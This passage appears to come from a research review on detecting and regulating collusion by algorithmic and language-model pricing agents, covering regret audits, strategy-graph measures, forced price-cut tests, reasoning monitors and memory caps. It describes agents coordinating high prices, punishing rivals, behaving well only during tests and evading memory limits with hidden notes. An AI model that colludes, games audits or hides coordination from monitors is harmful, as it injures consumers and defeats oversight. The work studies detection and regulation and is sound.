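The audit can't use the weaker kind of regret, which compares a seller's earnings only with what it would have earned at a single fixed price. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognize customers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn the rival more, so it has no regret of the weaker kind. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and swap regret measures that missed gain.

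### Information that learning produces

Regulators could instead try to prevent pricing algorithms from exchanging useful information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that this may outlaw competitive algorithms too.

If no seller has swap regret in the long run, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a player's own move may carry information about what the others are doing. Suppose two players earn 1 each when they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and they choose left together half the time and right together the other half. Each always earns 1, but would average 0.5 by sticking to one side. An equilibrium is information-value-free if every player could do equally well with one fixed action.

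Given the full payoff table of a two-player game, a computer can find such an equilibrium quickly by solving a linear program for each pair of best fixed actions. But Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games, a learner without swap regret never gets close to one if its opponent shifts only gradually between options with almost the same payoffs, as many standard algorithms do. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, 2026) extends the result to every kind of learner in games with many players. In the worst case, the number of payoffs a learner must check grows exponentially with the number of players, even if an approximate answer is enough.

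A rule forbidding algorithms from generating any useful information about rivals could therefore conflict with a rule requiring low swap regret. But these theorems show only that some games are difficult, and ordinary markets may not be. In the market Nisan and Zerah studied, learners without swap regret end up so close to the competitive price that their prices contain little useful information.

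Anagnostides and Zheng also show that standard algorithms can avoid the weaker kind of regret without generating useful information. Avoiding this regret doesn't rule out high prices in general, but some of these algorithms also avoid dominated actions and so price competitively in Nisan and Zerah's market.

### Access to the pricing policies

If the authority can test what each program would charge after any history, it can look for punishments that never occur in ordinary play. Eschenbaum and Meylahn do this with strategy graphs, in which an arrow leads from each pair of last prices to the pair that follows. With three possible prices, the graph has nine such pairs, or states.

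The table shows three policies that both sellers might follow.

| | Always charge the low price | Punish for one round | Punish forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next prices after high, high | Low, low | High, high | High, high |
| Next prices after low, low | Low, low | High, high | Low, low |
| Next prices after any other pair | Low, low | Low, low | Low, low |
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A path starts at a state and follows the arrows until play settles. The maximum betweenness is the largest number of paths that pass through any one state, counting the path that starts there and excluding the state where play settles. Under the competitive policy, every state leads straight to "low, low", so each other state is only on its own path and the maximum is 1. With a one-round punishment, play settles at "high, high". Seven states lead there through "low, low", which also has its own path,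 so the maximum is 8.

A high betweenness score shows that many different disturbances lead to the same punishment before high prices return. Betweenness doesn't measure memory, since the policy with a score of 8 needs only a two-state automaton, with one state for charging the high price and one for the low price.

The three-price game has 101 Nash equilibria across all discount factors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify 28 as competitive, 48 as partly collusive and 25 as fully collusive. The maximum betweenness is 1 in every competitive equilibrium, between 3 and 8 in the partly collusive ones and between 5 and 8 in the fully collusive ones.

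They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in a market with fifteen prices, using discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with the number of states leading directly to the resting point, and 0.57 with the average number of steps to reach that point. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in the index, so these measures can help an authority decide which sellers to investigate but aren't enough to decide a case. The measures worked best for patient learners. With a discount factor of 0.1, where hardly any pair colluded, betweenness was almost uncorrelated with the index.

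An authority needs the policies of all the sellers, because one policy may collude only with a particular partner. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched sellers that had trained separately, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss collusion enforced by permanent punishment. Under the last policy in the table, two sellers who start with high prices keep them forever, but the other eight states all lead permanently to "low, low". The measures use only the largest connected part of the graph, which here looks entirely competitive. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 contain a grim trigger of this kind. Starting from the highest-price resting point instead doesn't help, because the correlation between betweenness and collusion then drops to 0.02.

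The Q-learners rarely learned permanent punishments, but a firm could deliberately program one. Grim trigger, which punishes permanently, is also among the simplest strategies that can sustain high prices, so a monitor should check separately whether high prices would persist if the sellers started with them.

The graph also grows quickly. With three sellers, fifteen prices and two rounds of recall, it has about 11 million states. For two language models given a hundred rounds of history, the number of possible price histories has 236 digits. The method also assumes that each policy is fixed and always responds the same way to the same history. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off that works in every market, and they stress that a suspicious graph is not a finding of collusion.

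### Forcing a price cut

For language models, an authority can test a few important histories instead of mapping them all. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copy a running market along with the agents' histories, notes and random seeds. They lower one seller's price in the copy for a single round, then compare the rival's next price there with its next price in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1.

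When one seller cuts its price, a rival that cares only about current profit would lower its price too, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable.

By this test, one of the nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained punished its rival. That agent ran on GPT-5.2 and had a response of 1.01, although only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like outcomes.

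Tran and Yu also trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a seller that copied its last price, and another version against a seller that kept undercutting it. Each version earned about 96 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel when it played a copy of itself. Profits alone could not have distinguished the two versions, but the first didn't respond to a price cut, while the second matched it in full. The result for the second version was less reliable, since only four of nine training runs produced sellers that punished a 10 per cent cut enough to make it unprofitable.

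On average, the sellers that had learned to match price cuts made a 20 per cent cut unprofitable, but not a cut of 5 per cent or less. A test with only one size of cut could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

An authority would need the sellers' cooperation to copy their agents, and the copies may not behave identically. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without any price cut, the answers matched in 94 to 98 per cent of calls for models run on their own machines, but in only 23 to 45 per cent for models accessed through OpenAI's servers. These mismatches add noise, so the test needs more repetitions.

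A seller might also program its agent to behave well during tests. For this reason, Hartline and colleagues prefer to audit data from the real market, and they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, but this doesn't necessarily make coordination easy to spot. Lee and Park compared the influences that agents described with those that statistical tests found in their prices, and found that agents can report these influences accurately and still price collusively. A monitor that looks only for discrepancies between agents' written reasoning and their behaviour may therefore miss such agents.

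Agents' reasoning can give useful leads, since some agents openly describe cooperative aims. But it can also suggest threats that don't exist. In Tran and Yu's experiments, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Lee and Park conclude that authorities should rely mainly on audits of pricing behaviour.

### Memory as a trigger for scrutiny

Forced price cuts are too costly to try on every seller, so an authority might want a simpler measure to decide which sellers to test. The table compares three candidate measures with the response to a forced cut.

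| Measure | Can a monitor observe it? | Does it predict coordination? | Can notes or tools change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of visible history | Yes, if the operator discloses the agent's inputs | Poorly, because cooperation can rise or fall with it | Yes, because a note can preserve older events |
| Number of states | Only as a lower bound | Punishment needs at least two, but having them doesn't mean an agent will punish | Yes, even a short note can multiply it |
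| Model size | Only if the developer discloses it | Poorly, once the agent can price competently | No, but they can add memory to a small model |
| Response to a forced price cut | Yes, with copies of the agents and the market | It detects punishment, but not high prices without it | Yes, but the test includes them if it copies them too |

None of the first three would make a good trigger. One round of recall or two states can sustain high prices, and almost any useful pricing program has more memory than that. A trigger set this low would select nearly every seller, while a higher one would miss sellers that coordinate with little memory. Model size has the same problem, since the sellers that punished in Tran and Yu had only 0.6 billion parameters.

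Agents can easily evade memory limits with notes and tools. A program that stores only whether a rival has ever undercut the agent can carry out grim trigger, even if the agent sees no history. The ratio of an observer's recall to the coordinators' limits secret coordination against another player, but hidden notes can change that ratio just as easily.

The response to a forced price cut is the most informative of the four, but an authority needs a separate reason to run the test. Unusually high prices, or margins that rise after several competitors adopt pricing algorithms, would be better reasons than the size of an agent's memory.

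### Would a cap on memory help?

A memory cap that still let sellers see the last round's prices would leave them able to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners remembered only the last round and still learned to do this. Removing all information about past prices would end only the coordination that depends on punishment.

Capping how many past rounds language models can see might even make their coordination more stable, since some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cooperated less when they could see more rounds. The same may not happen in markets, because the pricing experiments described earlier did not isolate the effect of a shorter history. Still, a regulator that cut the visible history from a hundred rounds to one or two could not be confident that prices would fall.

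A cap would also affect sellers that use past data for legitimate purposes, such as estimating demand. The cap may be unnecessary for some of these sellers, since Nisan and Zerah's learners price competitively however much they remember. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) raises the question of whether regulators should restrict the algorithms themselves, and how they could enforce such a rule.

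Limiting what agents know about their rivals may reduce collusion more than limiting how much history they can use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information their algorithms use to set prices. Keppo and colleagues' language models also raised prices much less when one seller had less data on competitors' prices than the other.

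Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three other interventions that leave memory unchanged, using agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market used by Fish and colleagues. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate collusion. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices, deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active seller that priced at random had the largest effect. Prices were only moderately high to begin with, so the same measures might work less well against stronger collusion.

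### Rules on algorithmic pricing

Liability for collusion under US competition law depends on an agreement, not on how much memory an agent has. Hartline and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that courts generally require evidence of an express agreement, and that in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". One difficulty is finding a remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

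Newer rules focus on algorithms and the information they use. The 2025 paper describes a 2024 San Francisco measure as a ban on automated rent-setting. According to the 2026 paper, 2025 laws in California and New York are meant to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms. Anagnostides and Zheng quote a 2025 statement by the US Department of Justice that firms should not base prices on insight from competitors' "non-public, competitively sensitive data". Restricting non-public data would not stop sellers from using grim trigger in a market with public prices.

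The 2025 paper also lists eight kinds of regulation that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, including bans, code inspections, standard tests and audits of pricing data. None of them uses a memory threshold. The list covers only the regulation of pricing, so it doesn't show whether any AI developer's safety framework has such a threshold. The standard tests could most easily cover how an agent uses its memory, because they could include a forced price cut.
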